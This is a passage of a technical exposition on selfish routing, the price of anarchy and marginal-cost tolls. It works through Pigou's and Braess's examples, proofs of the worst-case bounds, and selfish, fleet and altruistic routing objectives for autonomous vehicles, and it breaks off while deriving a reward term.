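# Selfish and collective routing objectives for autonomous vehicles: the price of anarchy and the design of rewards

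## How one vehicle's choice of route affects everyone's travel time

In selfish routing, every vehicle takes the route that is quickest for itself. This does no harm on an empty road network, but on a congested one each vehicle that joins a road slows the others there, and a driver looking for the quickest route has no reason to consider that delay. The economist Arthur Pigou described the resulting waste in 1920, road engineers formalised it in the 1950s, and computer scientists began to bound it exactly around 2000. Autonomous vehicles make the problem a practical one, because somebody has to decide what their routing software should minimise.

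Here, an autonomous vehicle (AV) is any vehicle whose software chooses its route to optimise a stated objective. That objective could be to minimise the vehicle's own travel time, the combined travel time of all the vehicles one company runs, or the combined travel time of everyone on the road. The subject here is only the choice of route. A separate literature covers how AVs change lanes, merge and keep their distance; Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, mention early work in which a single AV damped stop-and-go waves in the traffic around it. Such driving behaviour affects routing only when it changes the travel time on a road, for instance because AVs leave shorter gaps.

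### Travel-time functions

A travel-time function gives the time needed to cross a road as a function of the traffic on it. (Computer scientists call it a latency function.) Roughgarden (2002), in *Selfish Routing*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, asks three things of such a function: it is never negative, it has no jumps, and it never falls as traffic grows. Traffic modellers often use the version named after the US Bureau of Public Roads, which has the form

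t(x) = t₀ · (1 + θ · (x/m)ⁿ)

Here x is the traffic on the road, t₀ is the travel time when the road is empty, and m is the road's capacity. The constants θ and n set how sharply travel time rises with traffic. Fourth powers (n = 4) are among the most popular choices in transport science, according to *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007). Doubling the traffic then multiplies the congestion part of the travel time by sixteen, so an extra vehicle causes far more delay on a busy road than on a quiet one.

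For simplicity, the basic model also assumes that a route's travel time is the sum of the travel times on its roads. The number of trips is fixed, so nobody stays at home because of a jam. Each driver is such a small part of the traffic that one driver's change of route has almost no effect on any road's travel time. The measure of congestion is the total travel time of all vehicles.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

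In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop proposed two criteria for how traffic might spread over alternative routes. Under the first, now called user equilibrium, all routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can save time by switching routes alone. Under the second, called the system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible, which also minimizes total travel time when the number of trips is fixed. Wardrop noted that the system optimum also keeps the fewest vehicles on the road at any moment, because quicker journeys take vehicles off the road sooner.

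The first criterion describes how drivers who know the roads are predicted to behave when they choose whichever route suits them best, while the second is a target. The two can give similar results. In Wardrop's worked example, with three alternative routes, the advantage of the second was "not very great". Two small networks show how the difference can be larger.

### Pigou's two roads

In Roughgarden's telling of Pigou's example, morning commuters can take either of two roads from a suburb to a train station. One road is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the commuters uses it.

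Suppose every driver is selfish. The narrow road takes an hour when everybody is on it and less otherwise, so nobody has a reason to take the long road. In the resulting user equilibrium, all the traffic takes the narrow road (x = 1) and everyone spends an hour travelling.

Now let a planner choose x. A share x of the drivers spends x hours, and the remaining 1 − x spends 1 hour, so the average is

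x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 45. Selfish routing therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it would be under the best split of traffic.

No driver is worse off than at the equilibrium, since those on the long road still spend an hour. But the arrangement does not last once drivers are free to choose, because anyone on the long road can cut the trip to about half an hour by switching. Drivers keep switching, each for their own benefit, until the narrow road is full again.

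The system optimum leaves no one worse off in this example, but with other travel times it can. Roughgarden also considers a long road that is nearly twice as slow. If it takes 1.8 hours, selfish drivers still all use the narrow road and still spend an hour. The system optimum now sends a tenth of them down the long road so that the other nine tenths can arrive in 0.9 hours. This lowers the average from 1 hour to 0.99, a saving of one per cent, but a tenth of the commuters each travel for 48 minutes longer.

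### Braess's network

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network in which a new road makes every driver slower. In the simple version that Roughgarden uses, two routes lead from start to finish, one through point V and the other through point W. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 1 hour. The narrow road comes first on the route through V and last on the route through W. The traffic splits evenly, so every driver needs 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

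Then the authorities build a link from V to W that takes no time to cross, so a driver can now take both narrow roads. The first driver to do so needs 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 hour, half an hour less than everyone else. Others follow, because a narrow road never takes longer than the wide road it replaces. Eventually all the traffic uses both narrow roads, each of them takes a full hour, and every driver needs 2 hours. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since either of the old routes now also takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours. If all the drivers ignored the link, each would need only 90 minutes again.

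In Braess's original example, given in English translation in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), adding a link shortens journeys in light traffic, lengthens them in moderate traffic and makes no difference in heavy traffic. With 2 units of traffic, everyone uses the link and the journey takes 52 instead of 61. With 6 units, the journey takes 92 with the link and 83 without it. With 20 units, nobody uses the link.

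### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much travel time selfish routing wastes. It is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total travel time at the system optimum, so a value of 1 means that selfish routing wastes none. Roughgarden credits the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou with the definition.

The price of anarchy on Pigou's roads is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. In Braess's network with the link, the best traffic pattern leaves the link empty, so the ratio is 2 divided by 3/2, also 4/3. This is the highest possible ratio for any network whose travel-time functions are all straight lines. Braess's original figures, with 6 units of traffic, give a ratio of 92/83, or about 1.11. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because some games have several equilibria of different quality. In the basic traffic model,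 all user equilibria have the same total travel time, so they all give the same ratio.

The price of anarchy is a rather coarse summary. It compares traffic in which everyone is selfish with traffic under perfect coordination, and does not cover traffic in which only some vehicles are selfish. It also does not distinguish a network where all drivers lose a little time from one where a few lose a lot.

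### Marginal cost

What a selfish driver leaves out of account has an exact form. The marginal cost of a vehicle is the extra time that one more vehicle causes. With the vehicle's own travel time included, it is

t(x) + x · t′(x)

The first term is the vehicle's own travel time. In the second, t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises as traffic is added, and x is the amount of traffic affected, so their product is the delay to others. On Pigou's narrow road, t(x) = x and t′(x) = 1, so the marginal cost is x + x = 2x. On the long road, t(x) = 1 and t′(x) = 0, so the marginal cost is 1 + 0 = 1.

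If a thousand drivers all take the narrow road, each adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to every other driver's trip. Together, the other 999 lose almost exactly an hour. Each driver on the full narrow road therefore adds about two hours to the total travel time, including the hour of the driver's own trip. On the long road, the same driver would add only one. A selfish driver has no reason to switch, because the trip takes an hour on either road. Drivers who counted everybody's time would switch to the long road until the time added by each driver on the narrow road, 2x, had fallen to 1. This happens at x = 1/2, the system optimum.

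Roughgarden shows that, under a mild condition on the shape of the travel-time functions, any traffic pattern is a system optimum exactly when it would be a user equilibrium for drivers who perceived marginal cost instead of travel time. The marginal cost is the driver's own travel time plus the delay the driver adds for others. Selfish drivers ignore this second term, which Roughgarden calls "conscientious," and a marginal-cost toll charges them for it.

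Yi and Wei include the vehicle's own travel time in the marginal cost, but Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They measure the effect on other vehicles in a traffic simulator by removing one AV, running the day again with every other vehicle on the same route, and adding up the changes in the others' travel times. Adding the removed vehicle's own time to this total gives the marginal cost as Yi and Wei define it.

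### What an autonomous vehicle changes

The arithmetic is the same for human drivers and AVs. Human drivers are selfish in this sense more or less by default, out of habit and experience, but somebody has to write the rule an AV follows. That could be the maker, the operator, the owner or a regulator, and their choice matters because the same rule can be copied into a very large number of vehicles. If one of the thousand drivers on Pigou's narrow road moves to the other road, total travel time falls by about one hour out of a thousand, whereas if five hundred move, it falls by 250 hours.

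Whoever sets the routing objective may have no particular interest in the city's traffic. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, consider two such parties: a commercial controller that routes a fleet of AVs, and a commercial guidance service whose subscribers follow its instructions exactly. The service's "fleet" may therefore consist of ordinary cars driven by people. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, point out that a fleet's objective may differ from the city's, and think that some regulation may become indispensable. The AVs in their model drive just as people do, so any change in travel times comes from the routes.

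Giving many vehicles the same objective is different from coordinating them. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) gives every AV in a simulation run the same objective through its reward, the score that a learning program tries to improve. Each vehicle then learns separately, without communicating with the others. By contrast, in the model by Jamróz and colleagues, an operator decides each day how many of the fleet's vehicles take each route.

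### Selfish, fleet and altruistic objectives

Write Tⱼ for the travel time of vehicle j. A vehicle i that belongs to a fleet F could have any of these objectives:

- Selfish: minimise Tᵢ, its own travel time.
- Fleet: minimise the sum of Tⱼ over the vehicles j in F.
- Altruistic: minimise the sum of Tⱼ over all vehicles j on the road, human drivers' included.

On a single road, the objectives differ in how much of the delay to others the vehicle counts. A selfish vehicle counts only its own travel time, t(x). An altruistic one counts the marginal cost, t(x) + x · t′(x), as Yi and Wei prove for AVs that each try to lower the total travel time. A vehicle with the fleet objective counts t(x) + x_F · t′(x), where x_F is the fleet's own traffic on that road, so it includes the delay to other vehicles in its fleet but not to the rest of the traffic. This objective is the same as the selfish one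 when the fleet is a single car, and the same as the altruistic one when the fleet makes up all the traffic.

Suppose AVs make up a share α = 1/4 of the traffic on Pigou's roads and one operator runs them all. Human drivers take the narrow road in every case because it is never slower for them. The average travel times, in minutes, are as follows.

| AV objective | AVs on the long road | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
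|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | none | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fleet | half | 56.3 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| Altruistic | all | 60 | 45 | 48.8 |

The altruistic objective lowers total travel time the most, but the AVs spend the same hour as under selfish routing while human drivers save fifteen minutes. The fleet objective saves the fleet some time, but it saves human drivers more, even though the operator ignores their time. This ranking does not hold on every network. Pigou's long road takes the same time however many vehicles the operator sends there, but Yi and Wei derive conditions on other networks under which altruistic AVs increase total travel time.

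The word "collective" can refer to the vehicles of one fleet or to everyone, so it can mean either the fleet objective or the altruistic one. In the title of the paper by Psarou and colleagues, it refers to the AVs, and "social awareness" adds the other road users. Jamróz and colleagues call a fleet selfish when it minimises its own collective travel time, which is the fleet objective above. They call a fleet "altruistic" when it minimises only human drivers' travel time, and "social" when it minimises everyone's. Akman and colleagues use "altruistic" for everyone's average travel time and "social" for an equal mix of the vehicle's own time and everyone's.

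Because these labels are not used consistently, the formula is a safer guide to what an objective means. Jamróz and Kucharski write a fleet's objective as a weighted sum of the human drivers' total travel time and the fleet's own. A weight of 0 on the human drivers' time and 1 on the fleet's gives the fleet objective. Setting both weights to 1 gives the altruistic objective, where "altruistic" refers to everyone's total travel time.

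## Proofs about traffic in which every vehicle is selfish

When travel times are linear in traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, the value in Pigou's and Braess's small examples, even in large networks with many origins and destinations. Steeper travel-time functions allow a higher price of anarchy, and the exact limit is known for the common ones. The proofs assume nothing about the vehicles except that each takes the quickest available route, so the results apply to both selfish AVs and human drivers.

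### Why an equilibrium exists

Drivers who keep switching to whichever route is quicker might, for all one can tell in advance, never settle. So the first thing to prove is that a user equilibrium exists at all. Roughgarden credits the proof to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, who in 1956 found a single quantity that is at its lowest exactly when traffic is in equilibrium. Write fₑ for the traffic on road e and tₑ for that road's travel-time function. Beckmann's potential function is

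Φ(f) = Σₑ ∫₀^fₑ tₑ(s) ds

Φ can be calculated by adding vehicles to each road one at a time and summing the road's travel time as each one joins. This sum counts the early vehicles at the uncongested time, so Φ is never larger than the total travel time, which counts every vehicle at the final, congested time.

Moving a small amount of traffic δ from route P to route Q changes Φ by approximately δ times Q's travel time minus P's. If P is slower, the move lowers Φ. No such move is possible at a minimum of Φ, so every route in use there is a quickest route, which is Wardrop's condition for a user equilibrium. A minimum always exists because Φ is continuous and the possible traffic patterns form a closed and bounded set. Travel times never fall as traffic grows, so Φ is convex (bowl-shaped). Every equilibrium is therefore a minimum, and any two equilibria have the same travel time on each road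 and the same total travel time.

On Pigou's roads, Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road (x = 1). Total travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, so selfish drivers jointly minimise Φ but not total travel time.

If the travel-time functions are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, total travel time is at most d + 1 times Φ. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) showed that, because the equilibrium has the lowest Φ, its total travel time is at most d + 1 times that of any other pattern. For linear functions, this gives a price of anarchy of at most 2, though a smaller bound is possible.

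### The 4/3 theorem

The main theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos is that if the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, tₑ(x) = qₑx + rₑ, with qₑ and rₑ nonnegative, then total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the total at the system optimum. This bound holds for any network, with any number of origins and destinations.

Their proof takes several pages. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gives one that takes a few lines. Let f be the user equilibrium, x any other way of routing the same trips, and C the total travel time.

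First, freeze the travel time of every road at its equilibrium value, tₑ(fₑ). At these frozen times every vehicle is already on a quickest route, so rerouting the trips cannot lower the total:

C(f) = Σₑ tₑ(fₑ) · fₑ ≤ Σₑ tₑ(fₑ) · xₑ

This is the variational inequality. For linear functions its right-hand side is Σₑ (qₑfₑ + rₑ) · xₑ. The awkward part is the product fₑxₑ, which mixes the two traffic patterns. To separate them, use the fact that a square is never negative. Since (xₑ − fₑ/2)² ≥ 0,

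fₑxₑ ≤ xₑ² + fₑ²/4

Put this into the right-hand side:

Σₑ (qₑfₑ + rₑ) · xₑ ≤ Σₑ (qₑxₑ + rₑ) · xₑ + ¼ Σₑ qₑfₑ²

The first sum on the right is C(x). The second sum is at most a quarter of C(f), because C(f) = Σₑ (qₑfₑ² + rₑfₑ). Therefore C(f) ≤ C(x) + ¼ C(f), so ¾ C(f) ≤ C(x). Taking x to be the system optimum gives the theorem.

Pigou's example reaches 4/3 because every inequality in the proof holds with equality there. The narrow road carries 1 unit of traffic at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, so the squared term is zero, and the travel time on the only road used at equilibrium has no constant term.

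In their longer proof, Roughgarden and Tardos observe that with linear functions, the marginal cost of a road at half its traffic, 2q(f/2) + r, equals its travel time at full traffic, qf + r. Selfish drivers therefore spread themselves over the roads in the proportions that would be ideal if there were half as many of them. They also show that selfish routing wastes nothing if every constant term rₑ is zero, so that each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic. Marginal cost is then twice the travel time on every road, so drivers who compare travel times make the same choices as they would if they compared marginal costs. Selfish routing is therefore wasteful only if the roads differ in the share of their travel time that is due to congestion.

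The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. In a network with one origin and one destination, the traffic pattern that drivers settle into after a road closes was already possible before the closure, so its total travel time cannot be lower than that of the system optimum of the full network. With linear functions, closing roads can therefore shorten journeys by at most a quarter.

### Steeper travel-time functions

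Pigou's example gets worse when the narrow road is more sensitive to traffic. Let it take xᵈ hours instead of x, and leave the long road at 1 hour. Selfish drivers still all take the narrow road and spend an hour. A planner who puts a share x of them there gets an average of

xᵈ⁺¹ + (1 − x)

which is lowest where (d + 1)xᵈ = 1. The narrow road then takes only 1/(d + 1) hours, and the average is 1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d). The price of anarchy is one hour divided by this average:

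1 / (1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d))

Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that a network's price of anarchy cannot exceed this figure if its travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients.

For d = 1, the second term of the denominator is 2⁻² = 1/4, and the bound is 1/(3/4) = 4/3. For d = 4, the degree in the standard Bureau of Public Roads function, the second term is 4 × 5^(−5/4), or about 0.535, and the bound is 1/(1 − 0.535), or about 2.15.

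| Degree d | Drivers on the narrow road at the optimum | Their travel time (minutes) | Average for all drivers (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 45.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 20 | 36.9 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 15 | 31.7 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 | 27.9 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.5 | 17.1 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6 | 3.3 | 18.3 |

When the function is very steep, a planner can make the narrow road almost free-flowing by diverting only a few drivers. Selfish drivers would not stay diverted, because any of them could save time by switching back to the narrow road. As the degree d grows, the optimal average travel time falls towards zero while the selfish average stays at an hour. The price of anarchy therefore grows roughly in proportion to d/ln d and has no upper limit over all polynomials.

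On a road with a hard capacity, travel time rises extremely steeply as the road fills. Queueing models represent this with the function t(x) = 1/(u − x), which goes to infinity as traffic x approaches the capacity u. Roughgarden's bound for such functions depends on how close to capacity the traffic can get. If total traffic is at most 75% of the smallest road's capacity, the price of anarchy is at most 1.5. At 99% the bound is 5.5, and it grows without limit as traffic approaches 100%.

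Correa and colleagues studied networks in which roads have fixed capacities and nobody can enter a full road. In these networks, equilibria can be arbitrarily bad even when the travel-time functions are linear. In their example, each of the two narrow roads in Braess's network can carry only half the traffic, and a very slow road runs directly from start to finish. If half the drivers take both narrow roads, those roads are full and the other half must take the slow road. The same network has a good equilibrium, in which every driver uses one narrow road and one wide road. Without capacities, all equilibria have the same total travel time, but with capacities they can differ. Correa and colleagues prove that the bounds for networks without capacities still hold for the best equilibrium, but the model doesn't guarantee that drivers will reach it.

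### Why the shape of the network does not matter

Two parallel roads can already produce the worst case, even though real networks have thousands of junctions and drivers with different destinations get in each other's way. This is because the proof can treat one road at a time.

Fix a set of allowed travel-time functions, and let B be the largest value of

r · t(r) / [x · t(x) + (r − x) · t(r)]

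for any allowed function t and any amounts of traffic r and x. This is the price of anarchy of a Pigou network. The top line is total travel time when all r vehicles take the narrow road, and the bottom line is the total when x of them do and the rest take a long road whose travel time is always t(r). Rearranged, the definition of B gives, for every road in any network,

xₑ · tₑ(xₑ) ≥ fₑ · tₑ(fₑ)/B + (xₑ − fₑ) · tₑ(fₑ)

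Let f be the equilibrium and x the optimum. When we sum over all roads, the left side becomes C(x) and the first term on the right becomes C(f)/B. The last term becomes the difference between the two sides of the variational inequality, which is never negative. So C(x) ≥ C(f)/B, and the price of anarchy is at most B.

The argument uses the network's layout only through the variational inequality, which holds for every layout. The theorem therefore shows that no network is worse than the worst Pigou network with the same kind of functions, though most networks are much better. There are technical exceptions. For example, if the allowed functions do not include constants, the worst case may need many parallel roads instead of two.

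Braess's paradox, by contrast, does get worse in larger networks when travel times rise steeply with traffic. Roughgarden describes networks with n junctions in which closing the right roads cuts everyone's journey time by a factor of n/2 (rounded down). Even in the linear case, unless P = NP, no efficient method for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a journey time less than 4/3 times the best achievable, and leaving every road open already guarantees that much.

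### Selfish routing compared with twice the traffic

With arbitrary travel-time functions, the price of anarchy has no upper bound. But Roughgarden and Tardos showed that if the functions are continuous and never fall as traffic increases, selfish routing takes no more total time than optimal routing of twice as much traffic between the same places.

The proof raises each road's travel-time function to tₑ(fₑ), its value at the equilibrium f, wherever it was lower. Each road now takes at least its equilibrium time even when it is empty, so every trip takes at least as long as it did at the equilibrium. Twice as many trips therefore take at least 2C(f) in total, however a planner routes them. The change added at most fₑ · tₑ(fₑ) to the planner's total on each road, so at most C(f) over the whole network. With the original functions, the planner's total is therefore at least 2C(f) − C(f) = C(f).

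The steep version of Pigou's example shows that the theorem cannot be much improved. With d = 100, selfish drivers spend one hour each, for a total travel time of 1. If the number of drivers doubles, the planner puts 0.95 units of traffic on the narrow road and 1.05 on the long one, and the total is about 1.05.

More generally, if the planner has to route a fraction γ more traffic, the selfish total is at most 1/γ times the planner's. With 10% more traffic (γ = 0.1), the guarantee is only a factor of ten.

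Roughgarden restates the theorem as advice about building roads. If planners improve every road so that, at any level of traffic, it takes half the time it used to take with half that traffic, then selfish routing on the improved roads is at least as good as optimal routing on the old ones. For the queueing functions above, this means doubling every capacity. For a Bureau of Public Roads function, doubling capacity is not enough to meet the condition, because the travel time on an empty road must also halve, and widening the road does not change that time.

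### When single vehicles are not negligible

In the models so far, each vehicle is too small to affect any road's travel time by itself. In a model with a few large users, a user considering another route has to allow for the congestion it would cause there, and this can keep everyone on bad routes.

Suppose three drivers share six roads, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, each of which takes as many minutes as it has cars. Each driver has a direct route and a detour:

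| Driver | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three drivers go direct, no two cars share a road, so each driver needs 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all three take their detours, each A road carries two cars and each B road one, so each driver needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes and the total is 15. No driver gains by switching alone from the detour to the direct route. Driver 1, for example, would be the third car on A1 and the second on B1, which also takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Both patterns are therefore equilibria, and the total time in the worse one is 2.5 times as long.

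In 2005, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved that 2.5 is the worst possible ratio for linear functions when all users are the same size and each follows a single route. If users differ in size (the authors call this weighted demand), the worst ratio is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. The proof for weighted demand resembles the one for 4/3, with an extra term because each user counts its own effect on the new route. Summed over all users, the equilibrium condition becomes

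C(f) ≤ Σₑ qₑfₑxₑ + C(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √(C(f) · C(x)). This gives y² ≤ y + 1, where y² is the ratio C(f)/C(x). So y is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and y² is at most about 2.618.

For polynomials of degree d, the difference is much greater, because the worst ratio grows like d raised to a power proportional to d instead of like d/ln d. The double-traffic theorem also fails, and Awerbuch and colleagues show that no fixed multiple of the traffic would make it true for all polynomials.

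These worst cases are fragile. In the example, every driver on a detour is indifferent between staying on it and going direct. If driver 1 goes direct anyway, driver 2 can save 2 minutes by doing the same, driver 3 can then save 4, and the bad equilibrium no longer holds. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that whenever an equilibrium reaches the worst possible ratio for its class of games, every driver is indifferent between their equilibrium route and their route in the optimal pattern.

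One car among thousands has almost no effect on traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos prove a version of the double-traffic theorem for this situation. If one more vehicle lengthens the travel time on any road by at most 1%, total travel time under selfish routing is at most about 1.02 times the total under optimal routing of twice the traffic. The bounds of 2.5 and 2.618 matter more for models with a handful of vehicles, or for a large user that has to send all its traffic down one route.

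### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

The proofs also depend more than they seem to on the assumption that every vehicle takes exactly the quickest route. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) let drivers use any route at most a fraction ε slower than the quickest.

In one example, ten copies of Pigou's network stand in a row. Selfish drivers take all ten narrow roads and need 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the long road once, with a different tenth of the drivers doing so in each copy, every narrow road carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. Each driver then needs 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, while the quickest route, which uses all ten narrow roads, takes 9 hours. Everyone is on a route about 1% slower than the quickest but travels for 9% less time than when all drivers were selfish.

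For polynomials of degree d and small ε, total travel time can rise or fall by a fraction of up to about √(dε). Here the shape of the network does matter. If the network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, with no cross-links like the one in Braess's network, total travel time can rise by a fraction of at most ε but fall by about hε, where h is the largest number of roads on any route. A navigation service whose users tolerate small detours could thus save a good deal of time on some networks, but on others the same tolerance could add as much time if nobody coordinates their routes.

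### Very light and very heavy traffic

A worst-case bound holds for every amount of traffic, but a given network may be wasteful only at some amounts, as Pigou's roads show. Let M be the amount of traffic, with M = 1 in the original example.

| Traffic M | Total time, selfish | Total time, optimal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
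| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.03 |

With little traffic, everybody belongs on the narrow road, so selfish drivers choose correctly. With a lot of traffic, most drivers have to take the long road whether routing is selfish or collective. The price of anarchy peaks at M = 1, where selfish drivers are about to start using the long road. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear functions. If the possible patterns of demand are divided into regions according to which routes are in use, the price of anarchy within each region is highest on the boundary.

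*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy on every network with polynomial travel-time functions, provided that each origin and destination keeps a fixed share of the total traffic. If one route is strictly the fastest when the roads are empty, then in light enough traffic both selfish drivers and a planner would send every vehicle along it, and the price of anarchy is exactly 1. In heavy traffic, the term with the highest power dominates each travel-time function. If that power is d on every road, an additional vehicle on any road adds about d + 1 times its own travel time to the total, so selfish drivers rank the routes almost as a planner would.

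The general theorem assumes two conditions instead of polynomials. First, there must be a benchmark function c such that, for every road e, tₑ(x)/c(x) approaches a limit (possibly zero or infinity) as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. The benchmark must be "regularly varying", which means that c(kx)/c(x) approaches a finite, positive limit for every fixed k. Second, the best route between the worst-connected pair of places must behave like a positive multiple of the benchmark, a condition called tightness.

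Both conditions exclude actual counterexamples, though not very realistic ones. On three parallel roads with travel times xᵈ(1 + ½ sin(log x)), xᵈ and xᵈ(1 + ½ cos(log x)), the price of anarchy oscillates forever and never comes down to 1. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) gives an example where the price of anarchy keeps returning to arbitrarily high values as traffic grows.

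The requirement of fixed shares is more of a practical worry, because rush-hour traffic does not grow evenly across a city. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with Pigou's roads in one place and a separate road that never congests in another. If only the second place gains traffic, total traffic can grow without limit while Pigou's commuters stay at M = 1 and the ratio stays at 4/3. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues can relax the requirement only if the pairs of places that determine the congestion keep a non-negligible share of the traffic.

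How quickly the ratio approaches 1 as traffic M grows depends on the travel-time functions. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a result by Wu and co-authors for Bureau of Public Roads functions that all have the same power d. For these functions, the excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as M⁻ᵈ, so when d = 4 and traffic is heavy, doubling the traffic divides the bound on the excess by sixteen. The excess shrinks more slowly when the powers differ. On two parallel roads with travel times x³ and x⁴, it is about 0.026 · M^(−1/4), so traffic must grow sixteenfold to halve it, although it is small to begin with.

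Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that selfish routing is not the real cause of delay in heavy traffic, and that elaborate tolls or rerouting would gain little. The price of anarchy supports this only in relative terms. On Pigou's roads, the time wasted is the same 0.25 at M = 10 as at M = 1, and it looks small only because the total travel time has grown. The heavy-traffic theorem also depends on the travel times that polynomial functions predict for overloaded roads. Correa and colleagues cite transport researchers who object that these predictions have no real meaning, and that polynomial functions let a road carry any amount of traffic.

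### What a worst-case bound means for a real city

For a city whose roads follow the Bureau of Public Roads function with fourth powers, the bound of 2.15 means that total travel time could fall by at most 53% even if every vehicle were altruistic, given the same roads and trips. The bound does not estimate the actual saving, because it is the same for every such city and would rise to 3.5 if an engineer decided that tenth powers fitted the data better.

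Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, point out that the worst case depends on an unrealistic choice of routes. In the steep Pigou network, one road takes no time when empty and the other always takes an hour. They compare this to a commuter choosing between the direct way to work and a trip around the globe. Real drivers never consider such routes. In detailed movement data from tens of thousands of commuters in Singapore, close to 80% used routes that would take, on empty roads, at most twice as long as the shortest one.

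If all drivers limit themselves in this way, the bound for fourth powers falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and the largest possible saving from perfect coordination falls from 53% to 41%. If the alternative routes also share no junctions along the way, the bound is 1.37 and the largest saving is 27%. The shape of the network matters under this restriction, since two parallel roads are no longer as bad as the worst network. The lower figures are not guarantees for Singapore, because about a fifth of its commuters do not satisfy the assumption. *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008) also gives tighter bounds for networks where equilibrium travel times are not too far above those on empty roads.

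Even these bounds are well above the values calculated for particular networks. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed the price of anarchy for a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 528 pairs of origins and destinations, mostly fourth-power travel-time functions, and the five shortest routes for each pair. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rises before falling again. At the median traffic of 360,000 trips per hour it is about 1.005, so making every vehicle altruistic in that model would save about half of one per cent of total travel time.

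## Theory of tolls and rewards that count the delay a vehicle causes

When drivers choose routes by marginal cost (their own travel time plus the delay they cause others) instead of travel time alone, traffic settles into the system optimum. A toll can make a human driver account for that delay, and a term in the software's objective can do the same for an AV without any payment. The toll and the objective term follow from the same derivation but raise different practical difficulties.

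### The marginal-cost toll

The marginal-cost toll charges each vehicle for the delay it causes others, x · t′(x), calculated at the traffic x* that the road carries at the system optimum:

τ = x* · t′(x*)

In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) state the classical theorem that if every road charges this toll and drivers minimise travel time plus toll, the system optimum is a user equilibrium. To see why, suppose traffic is at the optimum and a planner moves a small amount δ of it from route P to route Q. Total travel time changes by δ times the difference between Q's marginal cost and P's, where each marginal cost includes the vehicle's own travel time. The total was already minimal, so P's marginal cost cannot be higher than Q's. At the optimum, marginal cost equals travel time plus toll, so a driver on P gains nothing by switching to Q.

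On Pigou's narrow road, t(x) = x, so the slope is 1. At the optimum, half the drivers take this road, so the toll is 1/2 · 1, or half an hour. The long road has a slope of 0 and needs no toll. Travel time and toll on the narrow road then add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 hour, the same as on the long road, and any further driver would make the narrow road the worse choice. If everyone values an hour at $20, the toll is $10.

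An authority can fix the toll at this value or let it vary with current traffic, charging x · t′(x). On the narrow road, the variable toll is x hours, and drivers stop joining when the travel time plus the toll, x + x, equals 1 hour. The two tolls give the same result here, but their results can differ when the authority has misjudged the road.

### The same term in a reward

An AV can carry the toll as a number in its software. Its reward for using a road would be

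−(t(x) + β · x · t′(x))

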